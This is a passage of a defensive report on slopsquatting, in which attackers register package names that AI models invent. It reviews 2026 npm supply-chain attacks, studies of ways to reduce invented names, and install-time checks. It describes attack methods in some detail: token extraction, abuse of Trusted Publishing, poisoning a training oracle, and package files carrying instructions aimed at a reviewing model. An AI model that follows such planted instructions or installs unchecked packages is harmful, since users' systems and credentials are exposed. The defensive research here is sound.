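The npm attacks reported in autumn 2026 mostly exploited software that people already used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes an attacker who used a genuine maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September to publish malicious versions of a real package. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that on 8 October attackers put malware in a release of the software kit for Tensorlake, a cloud service for AI agents. That package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, and researchers caught the bad release after about 11 minutes.

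Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports a weakness that did involve claiming names. Some maintainers had authorised a GitHub repository to publish their npm package and later renamed or deleted the repository. Anyone could register the abandoned name and publish new versions of the package. GitHub has since changed the system, and nobody knows whether an attacker exploited the weakness before then. These were real names that their owners had given up, much like the dead names Pandex found in company documentation.

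Criminals might neglect slopsquatting because a hijacked release, as in these attacks, goes straight to a package's existing users, whereas a slopsquatter has to wait for a model to repeat an invented name and for somebody to install the package.

Official warnings add little independent evidence. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) repeats the results of Netcraft's test of login pages, and ThaiCERT's August 2026 notice relays security researchers' findings.

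### Few confirmed victims

More than three years after Lanyado's warning, there seems to be no published case in which a named victim installed a package or opened a site whose name a model had invented and an attacker had then registered. The claims of attacks also come from companies that sell protection, which is a reason for some doubt. Unit 42's report lists Koi's software among Palo Alto Networks' products, so the two most prominent claims now come from the same vendor.

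Attackers also have simple ways to create plausible names without a model, such as adding a suffix to a real name. This method made up 43.6% of the naming tactics in Sonatype's analysis of packages that imitate well-known brands.

People often argue that an install made on a model's advice leaves little trace. Download counts don't show where a user found a package's name, and only the user and the AI company have the conversation that would show it. Agents add many more installs of this kind. Bloom Security, which found the GitHub weakness, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, usually without any review, according to Help Net Security.

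This would make confirmed victims rare even if slopsquatting were common, but it isn't evidence that slopsquatting is common. Some attacks through models have left traces, including the Solana trader's conversation and the record of Claude's change to the trading project. Investigators have found traces of attacks that used real addresses and packages, but apparently none of attacks that used invented ones, which is modest evidence that successful slopsquatting is still rare.

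One possible counterexample lacks the details needed to confirm it. In *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, Churchill (2026) gives a secondhand account of an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a malicious package. The engineer checked its source, saw that the repository was only a few days old and stopped. A model can't have learned about a package that new in training, so it either invented the name or found the package through a search, and only the agent's log could show which.

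The best-documented possible attack involves an npm package name that models in Churilov's study invented and that somebody later used to upload malware. It is unknown whether the attacker got the name from a model, or whether anyone installed the package on a model's advice.

AI companies that keep their users' conversations are in the best position to find out whether a model wrote the name of a malicious package before the attacker registered it. They could search past answers for the name and compare the dates with the registry's. They could also count how many users received the name after it was registered.

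## Trials of methods that make models invent fewer names

Attackers can register the names a model invents, so a model that invents fewer gives them less to exploit. Researchers have tried giving the model more information, retraining it and restricting what it can write. Others have built detectors that check each name after the model writes it. Most of these trials used small open models, and nearly all counted a name as correct if the registry listed it, no matter who had registered it.

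### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two models that are now well out of date, DeepSeek's coding model with 6.7 billion parameters and Meta's CodeLlama with 7 billion.

Retrieval means looking up relevant information and adding it to the prompt. For each of the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI, the researchers had a language model write questions that the package could help answer. This gave 65,000 statements, each pairing a package with a subject it could answer questions about. For each programming question, they searched for the five closest statements and added them to the prompt.

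For self-checking, the researchers asked the model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If it answered no, it had to try again without those packages, up to five times.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers took the answers from their main experiment, removed every invented name and trained the models on the remaining 560,000 examples. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented.

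| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in invented names, but it made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's success rate on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The training examples paired code or questions with lists of packages, so the models were trained to write lists instead of programs, which probably explains much of the loss.

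Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because it called most names valid, including its own inventions. In a separate test, the researchers asked four models whether individual names were valid Python packages. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek recognised their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with precision and recall of about 0.9, and performed equally well on names from other models.

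Even a check that is 90% accurate can reject more real packages than invented ones. Suppose a model names 1,000 packages and 40 are invented, about the rate Churilov found in 2026. The check would catch 36 of the 40, but it would also reject 96 real packages.

### Later tests of retrieval and self-checking

Two later papers tested these remedies on other small models and got less consistent results. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested each model on 1,000 rounds of programming tasks, which another model had written to provoke invented names. Retrieval lowered DeepSeek's invention rate from 8.39% to 5.77% but slightly raised that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, from 3.25% to 3.33%. It also raised the share of answers containing an invented name for two of Meta's Llama models. Self-checking helped all five models a little.

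The two remedies together cut CodeLlama's rate of invented names from 6.27% to 1.30%. But the model also recommended only 231 packages instead of 1,004, which may explain much of the apparent improvement.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested retrieval and self-checking on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Retrieval lowered the average hallucination rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, the best result of any method tested. It worked well in Python, Ruby and Rust, but in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, by 12.7 percentage points on average. According to the paper, the cause may be the index of npm packages or the way the search used it. A developer who adds retrieval therefore has to test it in each language.

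Self-checking lowered the average rate to 25.6%, but its effect varied widely by model. In Python, it cut the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised the rate for DeepSeek 6.7B from 12.6% to 26.4%. Making the models always choose the most probable next piece of text, which needs no extra step, also gave an average of 25.6%.

Some comparisons between methods depend on how the researchers count invented names. Python's standard library modules, such as `os` and `math`, are not on PyPI, and mistakenly counting them as invented raised the measured Python rates by up to 9.4 points. With correct counting, self-checking had a slightly lower Python rate than always choosing the most probable text (19.0% against 19.3%), but with the mistake its rate was higher (28.4% against 27.4%).

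A model can also avoid inventing names by suggesting a few famous packages that don't suit the task. To measure usefulness, the paper built each task from the description of a real package, then checked whether the model named that package or a similar one. Averaged over the models and methods, the original package appeared in only about 23% of cases. Another package may suit a task equally well, so the other 77% were not all mistakes. But the gap shows that a low rate of invented names is weak evidence that the model chose the right package.

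The hardest test put invented names into the requests, much as Dasu and colleagues did. Without a remedy, between 46.6% and 92.5% of the packages the models named did not exist, depending on the model and language. Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The best result was for Gemma 3, a small Google model with 4 billion parameters, where retrieval cut the Python rate from 77.2% to 11.4%. Methods that only change how a model chooses its next piece of text helped little, because the false name was already in the prompt and none of them checked whether it existed.

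### Changing the model without ruining its code

Newer retraining methods try to get the benefit of fine-tuning without the loss of programming ability. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe BOUND, a method that changes only a small part of the model. They start with questions to which the model gave both real and invented names, and measure which parts of the model most affect its preference for the invented ones. They then add small sets of extra weights to those parts, about 731 kilobytes in all, and train these weights to make the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while penalising changes elsewhere.

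The rate of invented names fell by 79.9% on the questions used for the editing and by 65.4% on new questions of the same kind. It fell by 34.0% when the models gave advice on install commands and by only 12.8% when they wrote code. BOUND measures the model's preference at the start of a list of packages, which may be why it carries over poorly to names inside a program. The 12.8% figure is the most relevant to developers, who usually see package names in code.

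Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, use a method they call adaptive unlearning. Unlearning is training that makes a model stop producing particular content, and researchers developed it partly to remove private data. Invented names are harder to remove because nobody has a complete list of them, so the method has to find them as it goes:

1. The model answers a set of programming questions and lists the packages it would use.
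2. A program compares each name with a copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely. It also holds the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before.
4. The model trains on the same answers several times before it writes new ones.
5. When a question no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the cycle continues.

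Holding the rest of the text steady was essential, because an early version without this step badly damaged the model's programming ability and sometimes made it generate text without stopping.

For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the rate of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, while the average score on four programming tests rose slightly, from 66.98 to 68.57. For one with 16 billion, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the average score also fell, from 77.4 to 73.17. This is a much better trade-off between reducing invented names and preserving programming ability than the fine-tuning of 2024 achieved.

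However, the researchers trained on only 20 questions, chosen because the models invented names in response, and tested on 40 ChatGPT rewordings of the same questions. The results show that the improvement holds when questions are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks. Rewording the questions during training clearly helped, since the rate on the test questions stayed above 10% without it and fell to 3.9% after six rounds.

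### Oracle poisoning

Adaptive unlearning needs a source that identifies which names are real, called an oracle. Here, the oracle is the copy of PyPI's list. *LLM Ghostbusters* warns that an attacker could exploit this by registering an invented name before the training begins. The list would then include the name, and the training would treat it as real. Instead of suppressing the name, the method would make the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. The paper calls this oracle poisoning. The training wouldn't reveal the problem, because the program can't tell an attacker's registration from an honest one.

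The paper raises this as a risk but did not test it. It suggests checking the list for such registrations before training, which requires someone to judge many packages individually. An older copy of the list would exclude attackers' recent packages, but the training would then also suppress the names of legitimate new ones. Churilov found that only about 1% of invented names were registered within six months, which suggests that few names would be affected. But an attacker would choose the names that models repeat most often, and registering one of them could be enough for an attack.

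The same weakness affects the 2024 fine-tuning, because it also used a registry list to decide which names to keep. Retrieval from the 20,000 most popular packages is harder to exploit, since an attacker's package would first have to become popular. Self-checking relies on the model's memory instead of the registry, so registering a name does not change the model's answer, though a later model could learn the name from its training text.

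### Restricting names while the model writes

A package name is either on a registry's list or not, so a program can prevent a model from writing any name that is missing. *PackMonitor* describes such a program for PyPI. It works as follows:

1. In advance, the program converts a list of 706,618 package names into a form that lets it check quickly whether a few letters could be the start of a listed name.
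2. While the model writes, the program looks for `pip install` commands inside blocks of code and leaves all other text alone.
3. After such a command, it blocks every next piece of text that could not lead to a listed name.
4. It lets the name end only when the letters written so far form a complete listed name.

With this program running, the rate of invented names fell to zero for all five models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. The models' HumanEval scores did not change, as one would expect, since the restriction applies only after an install command. By contrast, the paper reports that the HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7% for the fine-tuned DeepSeek model from 2024 and from 18.3% to 4.3% for the fine-tuned CodeLlama.

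The design almost guarantees the zero, because the program allows only names on its list and the test counts only missing names as invented. But when the program blocks the model's first choice, the model has to finish with a listed name that begins with the same letters, and that package may do something quite different. Unlike an unregistered name, such a substitute causes no installation error. The paper does not measure how often the substitutes suited the task.

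Similar restrictions on other kinds of code have had the same limitation. Maninger and colleagues restricted API calls, which eliminated invented endpoints, but the models still failed most of the synthetic tasks. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) restricted functions and parameters of Python libraries. This made nonexistent features rarer in one set of tasks, but its effect in two others varied by model.

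PackMonitor's guarantee also covers only `pip install` commands in a chat answer, not names in requirements files, which list a project's packages, or packages that agents install as they work. Like adaptive unlearning, it relies on PyPI's package list, so it doesn't block malicious packages that are already there. An operator could supply a shorter list of approved packages, which would exclude most malicious ones but also many useful packages that nobody has reviewed.

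Another group of methods adjusts the model's probabilities without consulting a list. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) compares predictions from the earlier and later layers (successive stages) of a model's calculation, and favours text to which the later layers give a higher probability than the earlier ones do. A trained policy controls when this comparison is used. The paper reports reductions in invented names of up to 6.5% in Python and 5.6% in JavaScript, compared with always choosing the most probable text.

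In the later test of eight small models, a version of this method lowered the rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but it gave the lowest rate of any method in only two, both with Mistral's model. Its rates on the two DeepSeek models were so high that the average rose from 29.7% to about 34%. The test may not have been entirely fair, because it appears to have replaced the trained policy with a fixed rule. A simpler method of the same kind, called DoLa, raised DeepSeek's rates above 80% in most languages. These adjustments are unreliable without information about which packages exist.

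### Detectors that examine a finished answer

A detector can work with any model, including one the user can't modify. *Names Can Hurt* describes a detector that first looks up each name on PyPI. If the name exists, a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, estimates whether the package is suspicious. The classifier uses eight features of the name, such as its length and its resemblance to a popular package, and two from the PyPI record, namely the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub.

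If the detector flags a name, the model tries again at a higher temperature. This choice is questionable because higher temperatures led to more invented names in the 2024 experiments, although it may help the model avoid repeating a wrong name. After two failed attempts, a larger model takes over.

The researchers tested Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 300 requests, including 105 intended to provoke invented names. The smaller model gave a clean answer to 186 requests at the first attempt and to another 28 at the second. The larger model, used as the backup, gave clean answers to 14 of the remaining 86, bringing the total to 228, or 76%. The researchers recommend using a backup model from a different family.

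"Clean" here means that the detector flagged nothing, so the 76% depends on the detector being right. About half of its flags (90) were for packages already on PyPI, which the researchers describe as squatted names or poor imitations of well-known projects. But 54 of those 90 were for six names, `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, that programmers correctly use to import established libraries. The detector reads import lines, so it may have flagged many correct programs.

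It has a table that matches import names with their packages, but uses the table only when PyPI has no package under the import name. This is sound, because if the table took priority, an attacker who registered an import name could pass as the real library. However, it raises a false alarm whenever an unrelated package already has the import name.

The classifier's apparent accuracy also rests on tests with only two to twelve invented names per model. The number of maintainers and the GitHub link supplied 82% of the information it used, and a handwritten rule with two features performed equally well. An attacker can easily add a GitHub link to a package's record, so the detector is better at catching careless attackers than careful ones.

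The detector in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. Each warning rule has a starting probability, which the detector updates as evidence accumulates. Each starting probability is labelled as coming from published measurements, the way the rule works or the researchers' own judgement. A company could block names that have a high probability of being invented and have a person check uncertain ones.

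They tested it on 1,734 Python programs from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On ordinary programming tasks, the rate of invented packages was close to zero once they allowed for mismatched import names. Churilov's higher rates came from different tasks.

The detector also checks an existing package's age, number of releases, author and summary. On questions about obscure or made-up libraries, these details produced ten warnings that a simple registry lookup would have missed. All ten concerned just two packages, each given a probability of about 0.30, and Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either is malicious. Their statistical test found the extra warnings significant, but it treated the ten as separate cases. Any difference also had to favour the new detector, because it keeps every warning from the registry lookup and can only add to them.

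On average, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.03. Most of that test was easy, however, because the detector's main warning depends on the same registry that largely supplies the correct answers. The detector's estimates have almost never been tested on registered but unfamiliar packages, which are the harder and more important cases.

### Who could use these methods

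None of the retraining or restriction trials used a model with more than 16 billion parameters, so the effect of these methods on the strongest models is unknown. Those models also invent fewer names to begin with, at rates of about 4% to 5% for the five that Churilov tested. The DeepSeek models in *LLM Ghostbusters* started above 20%, on questions chosen to provoke inventions. Larger models may therefore have already made some of the improvement seen in the small ones.

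Anyone can add retrieval or a detector to a model. An agent that searches before it writes a name is using a form of retrieval, and searching greatly reduced errors in the tests with new GitHub repositories. Retraining a model or blocking certain words as it generates text requires control of the model. People who run open models have that control, but users of ChatGPT or Claude depend on the company to make these changes. OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral told Spracklen and colleagues that they would consider the 2024 findings when developing future models.

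## Checks before a package is installed

A model can recommend the wrong package without inventing anything. It may tell someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files to run `pip install tabula`, and the command will work, because PyPI has had a package called `tabula` since 2012. But that package formats plain-text tables. The PDF tool is called `tabula-py`.

The packages `tabula` and `tabula-py` are easy to confuse because a program that uses `tabula-py` begins with `import tabula`. The tabula-py *FAQ* says that anyone who installed `tabula` and can't load the PDF function should uninstall `tabula` and install `tabula-py`.

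The details in this table come from PyPI's *tabula* and PyPI's *tabula-py* pages, and the download counts from Ecosyste.ms' *Projects* and code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*.

| | `tabula` | `tabula-py` |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Ascii table" | Reads tables in PDF files |
| Latest version | 1.0.5 | 2.11.0 |
| Files | One source archive, 9.5 kB | Source archive and ready-built package, 24.5 MB together |
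| Signed record of origin | None | Both files |
| Downloads in one month of 2026 | 32,992 | 382,822 |

Mirrors and automated builds account for some of the 32,992 downloads, and a few people may have wanted a text formatter. Many of the rest probably come from people or agents who wanted the PDF tool. Nothing suggests that `tabula` is harmful, but it is a good test case because it passes some of the usual checks and fails others.

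### Existence

The simplest check is to look the name up in the registry. A missing name is a good reason to stop, but `tabula` passes.

The developer Tim Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, gives another example of a name that passes an existence check. The PyPI package `haystack` searches a program's memory for data structures, but a developer asking about AI applications almost certainly wants `haystack-ai`.

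The check can also reject a legitimate name, as it did with the Ember names that all of Churilov's models produced. It can reject a company's private packages too, because public registries don't list them.

Schipper tried the check on the packages that coding agents had proposed on his own computer in August 2026. The logs contained 121 install commands and 34 distinct names. Only one name was unregistered, and it belonged to his own unpublished tool. An early version of his script also picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from the agents' sentences, and all three were registered names.

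This is one of the few studies of what agents install in everyday work. It found no invented names, but it checked only 34, so the true share could be as high as about 8%.

A registry lookup can show more than whether a name exists. When Churilov checked his names, he used separate categories for npm's holding pages for removed malware, npm packages withdrawn by their owners, and PyPI projects without files. A tool that counts all three as existing packages discards the registries' clearest warnings. Churilov also searched OSV for malware reports.

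### Identity

The next check is whether the project's own website or repository names the package. The user should start from the project and follow its install instructions to the registry. Starting from the registry page is a much weaker check, because the package's publisher writes that page and can link it to any well-known project. For the PDF tool, the project's documentation gives `pip install tabula-py` and warns against the other name.

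This check stops most slopsquatting, since an invented package has no genuine project behind it. But it depends on finding the right project page, and a search engine or chatbot may lead the user to an imitation. An attacker can also create an entire project, with documentation, for a package that imitates nothing. The package then does belong to the project, so the user has to decide whether to trust the project.

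Pandex found that official documentation can be wrong as well. A name that appears in both a project's documentation and its source repository, or in the dependency lists of established projects, is safer than one that appears in a single file.

### Publisher history and age

A package's history shows how long it has existed, how often its publisher has released new versions and what else the publisher maintains. The creation date matters most when checking for invented names, because a package that appeared last week can't be the established library a model seemed to describe. npm records this date directly, and on PyPI the date of the earliest uploaded file serves the same purpose.

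`tabula` is 14 years old, so it passes an age check, but its release history is a warning sign. According to PyPI's release list, its author, Ronnie Sun, published five versions between 5 September and 1 November 2012 and none since. A PDF library that people still recommend would normally have newer releases.

An attacker can get past this check by registering a name, publishing a harmless version and waiting, or by building up a record, as the PromptMink attackers did with their bait packages. Download counts are no better as a test of identity, as Eriksen's decoys showed.

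### Signed build provenance

Provenance is a record of where a package file came from. On PyPI and npm, it can include a signature showing which code repository and automated build produced the file. PyPI verified such a record for both `tabula-py` files on 9 November 2026. The single `tabula` file has no such record, but that doesn't count against it because it was uploaded in 2012.

A provenance record is stronger evidence than a link in a package description, because the publisher can't just type in somebody else's repository. But a slopsquatter can open a GitHub account, put malicious code in a repository and publish it from there with valid provenance, so the record helps only if the user already knows the correct repository.

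Provenance usually comes with a system called Trusted Publishing. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and build process may publish the package, and the build process proves its identity with a short-lived token. Maintainers then need no permanent publishing password that could be stolen, but attackers have found other ways to gain access.

According to the security company Rapid7, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development tools, in about six minutes on 11 May 2026. The attacker used weaknesses in the project's automated builds to extract the publishing token from memory, then published the versions through the project's legitimate process without changing it.

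Three weeks later, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried a worm that stole passwords and keys. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker used a maintainer's hijacked account to add a counterfeit release process on temporary branches, which are side copies of the code. The resulting packages had valid provenance because they came from Red Hat's repository.

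The npm flaw reported in October 2026 let outsiders publish from abandoned repository names because Trusted Publishing identified a repository by its address instead of by GitHub's permanent identification number. A user who compared a new version's repository address with that of earlier versions would probably have seen no difference.

Adebayo (2026) reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that the more than 1,500 affected packages had over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom Security reported it. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages. This does not mean the package was malicious.

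All of these cases involve real packages, so a user who chose the right name and confirmed it with the project could still have received an attacker's code, or been at risk of receiving it. A loss of provenance can also be a warning sign. GitHub says that when a package stops using Trusted Publishing, people investigate whether an attacker with stolen credentials published the new version.

The install tool pnpm, an alternative to npm's own, refuses a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one had if its `trustPolicy` setting is `no-downgrade`. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* lists the policy as off by default. It would probably not have stopped the TanStack or Red Hat attacks, because the evidence in those attacks was valid. It also can't check a slopsquatter's first version, because there is no earlier one to compare it with.

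### Inspection of the contents

Reading a package's files can show whether it matches the model's description. The size difference between the two tabula packages is already a hint, since 9.5 kB is very little code for a program that reads PDFs.

The user should download the archive from the registry's website and unpack it, because an install tool may run code from the package even before installation. Astral, which makes the Python install tool uv, explains that when a package comes only as source code, uv may have to build it to find out which other packages it needs. `tabula` comes only as source code.

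Inspection misses code that is not in the package's files, such as the code that the PhantomRaven and PromptMink publishers kept in separate packages, so an inspector has to follow every dependency. Attackers can also disguise code so that a quick reading reveals nothing.

A language model can do some of this reading, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, but the user should ask for the review before installing the package. The model should not have permission to run commands during the review, because the files may contain instructions meant for it.

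### A trial installation with scripts off

The last check is to install the package somewhere it can do little damage, such as a temporary virtual machine that holds no passwords, keys or customer data. Doing this with `tabula` would reveal the mistake at once, because the package lacks the PDF function.

Blocking install scripts removes one way for a package's code to run. npm has blocked them by default since version 12, released in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), the same release also stopped npm from fetching dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows it. The restriction on web addresses would have blocked PhantomRaven's method.

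Some packages need their scripts, so users can approve them individually. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) recommends running a normal install on npm 11.16 or later, reading the warnings and approving only the scripts the user trusts. npm saves the approvals in the project's settings file, where colleagues can review them.

Turning off scripts gave less protection in older versions of npm. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) describes how a dependency from a Git repository could include a settings file that made npm run a program of the attacker's choice, even with scripts off. Users of npm 11 can prevent this with the `--allow-git=none` option from version 11.10 onward.

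None of these settings stops a package's code from running when a program loads it. They also offer little protection with `npx`, because that command runs the package. A trial may also miss malware that waits, or that acts only when it finds something worth stealing.

### Lockfiles and internal mirrors

Few people will go through six checks for every install. Bloom found that a typical developer's machine gets two or three directly requested packages a day, not counting their dependencies. An organisation can check each package once and have its install tools enforce the result.

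A lockfile lists the exact version of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. It normally includes a hash for each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do. Version 26.1 of pip added experimental support for installing from a standard lockfile format, according to InfoQ (2026). When Willison (2026) tried it on two Python tools, the lockfile, which also covered their dependencies, ran to 519 lines.

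A lockfile ensures that everyone gets the same files as the person who created it. If that person, or an agent, chose a slopsquatted package, everyone who installs from the lockfile gets that package, with matching hashes. A check is most useful when somebody proposes a change to the lockfile, because a new name appears as a new entry that a reviewer can question.

An internal mirror is a company server that supplies packages in place of the public registry. A mirror that passes on everything from PyPI gives no protection against invented names. One that supplies only approved packages does, because an invented name will not be on its list. The procedure could work like this:

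1. The company sets its developers' tools, agents and build systems to install only from the mirror, and blocks direct access to the public registries.
2. When an agent asks for an unapproved package, the install stops with an error.
3. A reviewer carries out the checks, starting with identity, and approves or rejects the package and its dependencies.
4. The developer adds the approved version and its hash to the project's lockfile.
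5. Build systems install from the lockfile and stop if a hash does not match.

Requiring a reviewer's approval takes up the reviewer's time and makes developers impatient. If approvals take a week, people will try to avoid them. A reviewer who only checks that the package exists adds delay and almost no safety.

As a further precaution for private packages, npm's documentation advises companies to own their prefix on the public registry. This prevents dependency confusion attacks, because nobody else can then publish a package there under the same name.

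### Age gates and their defaults

An age gate makes an install tool ignore any version published less than a set time ago. This gives security companies and registry staff time to find malware before the tool will install it. The setting's name and units differ between tools, so the table shows how to set a seven-day gate in each.

| Tool | Seven-day setting | Default | If every version is too new |
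|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age=7` | Off | Stops with an error |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` | One day | Depends on who set the gate |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to=P7D` | Off | Finds nothing to install |
| uv | `exclude-newer = "1 week"` | Off | Finds nothing to install |

npm counts in days and pnpm in minutes, so a 7 copied from one to the other gives a gate of seven minutes. A guide by mcollina, in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, gives the oldest versions that support the feature: npm 11.10, pnpm 10.16 and Yarn 4.10. For relative periods such as a week, Python users need pip 26.1 or uv 0.9.17. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* describes a single option that passes the same number of days to both.

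pnpm is the only tool in the table with a gate on by default, pnpm having introduced it in version 11. But the default gate does not stop a newly registered package. If no version is old enough, pnpm installs one that is too new so that the command can succeed. This still protects users against a hijacked release of an established package, because there is usually an older version to fall back on. A slopsquatted package registered yesterday has no older version, so pnpm installs it.

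pnpm's age check becomes strict if the user sets the age explicitly, even to the default of 1,440 minutes. A team that relies on pnpm to guard against invented names should therefore set the age in its configuration.

The gates also need upload times from the registry or mirror. PyPI supplies them for every package, but an internal mirror may not. If they are missing, uv treats the file as unavailable, and pip was designed to stop with an error, as its developers explained on GitHub. pnpm skips the age check for that package unless the user changes another setting. JFrog's *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip* tells users of its mirror software to check that the mirror's replies include upload times.

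The gate has other gaps. uv applies it only to packages from a registry, not from Git repositories. Its pip-style commands also leave already installed packages in place unless the user requests a reinstall.

### What a seven-day gate stops

On 5 December 2026, a seven-day gate ignores everything uploaded after 28 November. The install fails if an attacker registered the invented name on 4 December, but succeeds if the attacker registered it on 5 September and nobody has noticed, because the package is three months old.

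A gate of 100 days would stop both packages but would also delay every security fix by more than three months. Even a short gate may prevent npm from installing a fix released the day before. In that case, npm keeps the vulnerable version, displays a warning and reports failure. Users can exempt particular packages, but each exemption also lets through a hijacked release of that package.

The argument for a short waiting period before installing new releases is that most malware is removed quickly. pnpm's documentation says that in most cases registries remove malicious releases within an hour, and *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* says that the vast majority are gone within hours. Neither source gives data, and both claims can cover only malware that somebody found, not packages that remain undetected.

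Of the attacks reported in 2025 and 2026, the malicious Tensorlake release was caught by researchers within minutes, so any of these gates would have blocked it. But the earliest PhantomRaven packages had passed the seven-day mark long before Koi Security reported them.

Slopsquatting is closer to PhantomRaven's case. A package under an invented name may have too few installs to draw attention, and the attackers have to wait for victims anyway, so a week's delay hinders them little.

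A gate makes it harder for an attacker to publish a harmless version first and add malicious code months later, because the tool keeps installing the harmless version for a week after the new one appears. That week is useful even if every user waits, because security companies' scanners fetch new versions whether or not anybody installs them.

### What the registries do

PyPI keeps a list of names that nobody may register. It also ignores differences in capitalization and punctuation, so an attacker can't register a second version of a name by changing a hyphen to an underscore. According to Schipper, these two measures blocked all but 41 of the 109 Python names on Churilov's earlier shared list. He also reports that Churilov could not get his npm findings through npm's security channels and took them to Socket instead.

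npm's similarity rule needs an existing name to compare with, and many invented names have no close relative. It did not stop Eriksen from registering `react-codeshift`, for example.

A stricter rule would not help much. PyPI has hundreds of thousands of names and npm has millions, so widening the limit would block names from many honest developers and still miss invented names that combine ordinary words. To catch those, the registry would need to know which names models invent, and these can change as models change.

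Registries also look for malware after someone has registered a name. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and GitHub, which runs it, scans each version of every package. Maintainers can "stage" a version, which keeps it private until a person approves it. GitHub announced in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that nobody can approve a staged version until the malware scan is complete.

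Most of GitHub's recent changes protect established packages from being taken over. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, GitHub promised stricter logins and more limited publishing tokens in response to a surge in attacks on registries. From about January 2027, tokens that skip the second login step will no longer be able to publish packages directly. Slopsquatters don't need stolen tokens, because they publish their own packages from their own accounts.

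npm's holding pages protect people who follow the same bad advice later, but only once somebody has found the malware. PyPI makes the limits plain on every package page, including `tabula`'s. It describes itself as a service for distributing packages, not for auditing them, and says that it can't guarantee that a package is safe or suitable.

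## Checks on web addresses, endpoints and agents' network access

Every registered domain has a public record, but few people look at it before they type a password or paste an address into a program. They go by whether the page loads, whether the browser shows a secure connection and whether a security filter flags it. An attacker's domain can pass all of these tests on the day it is registered.

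### Why the usual signs say little about the owner

A page that loads shows only that somebody has put a server behind the name. If a model invented the name, a loading page is a bad sign, because an unregistered domain would have produced an error. The page's appearance doesn't show that it is genuine either. The Montana Empire phishing kit copied a postal service's shop pages and, according to Unit 42, kept updating the copies to match changes on the live site.

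A security certificate lets the browser encrypt the connection. Issuers normally check only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a particular file to appear on the site. Someone who registered the domain an hour ago can therefore get a certificate, often for free. Some certificates also name an organisation that the issuer has verified, but browsers don't display the name prominently, and programs that call an API rarely look for it.

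Reputation filters fail for a different reason, according to Unit 42. Blocklists depend on past reports, threat feeds depend on attacks that somebody has already seen, and reputation scores need time to build up. A newly registered domain has no history, so a filter that blocks only known bad sites lets it through. Unit 42 saw some of its predicted domains carry malicious content within hours of registration, and the Montana Empire kit was on the server before the attacker had registered the domain. An attacker can also delay detection by showing automated scanners a harmless page.

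A filter can instead block any domain that is too new. Like an age gate for packages, this misses malicious names older than the cutoff. A 30-day rule would have blocked Montana Empire at first, but it would have missed the fake site of the bank in the United Arab Emirates, whose domain was 11 months old when Unit 42's program generated the same name.

### Evidence that does bear on ownership

The safest address is one the user already has from a trusted source, such as a contract, a bank card or the settings page of an existing account, because the user then doesn't need to judge the model's version. A password manager makes a similar check automatically by offering a saved password only on the domain where the user saved it.

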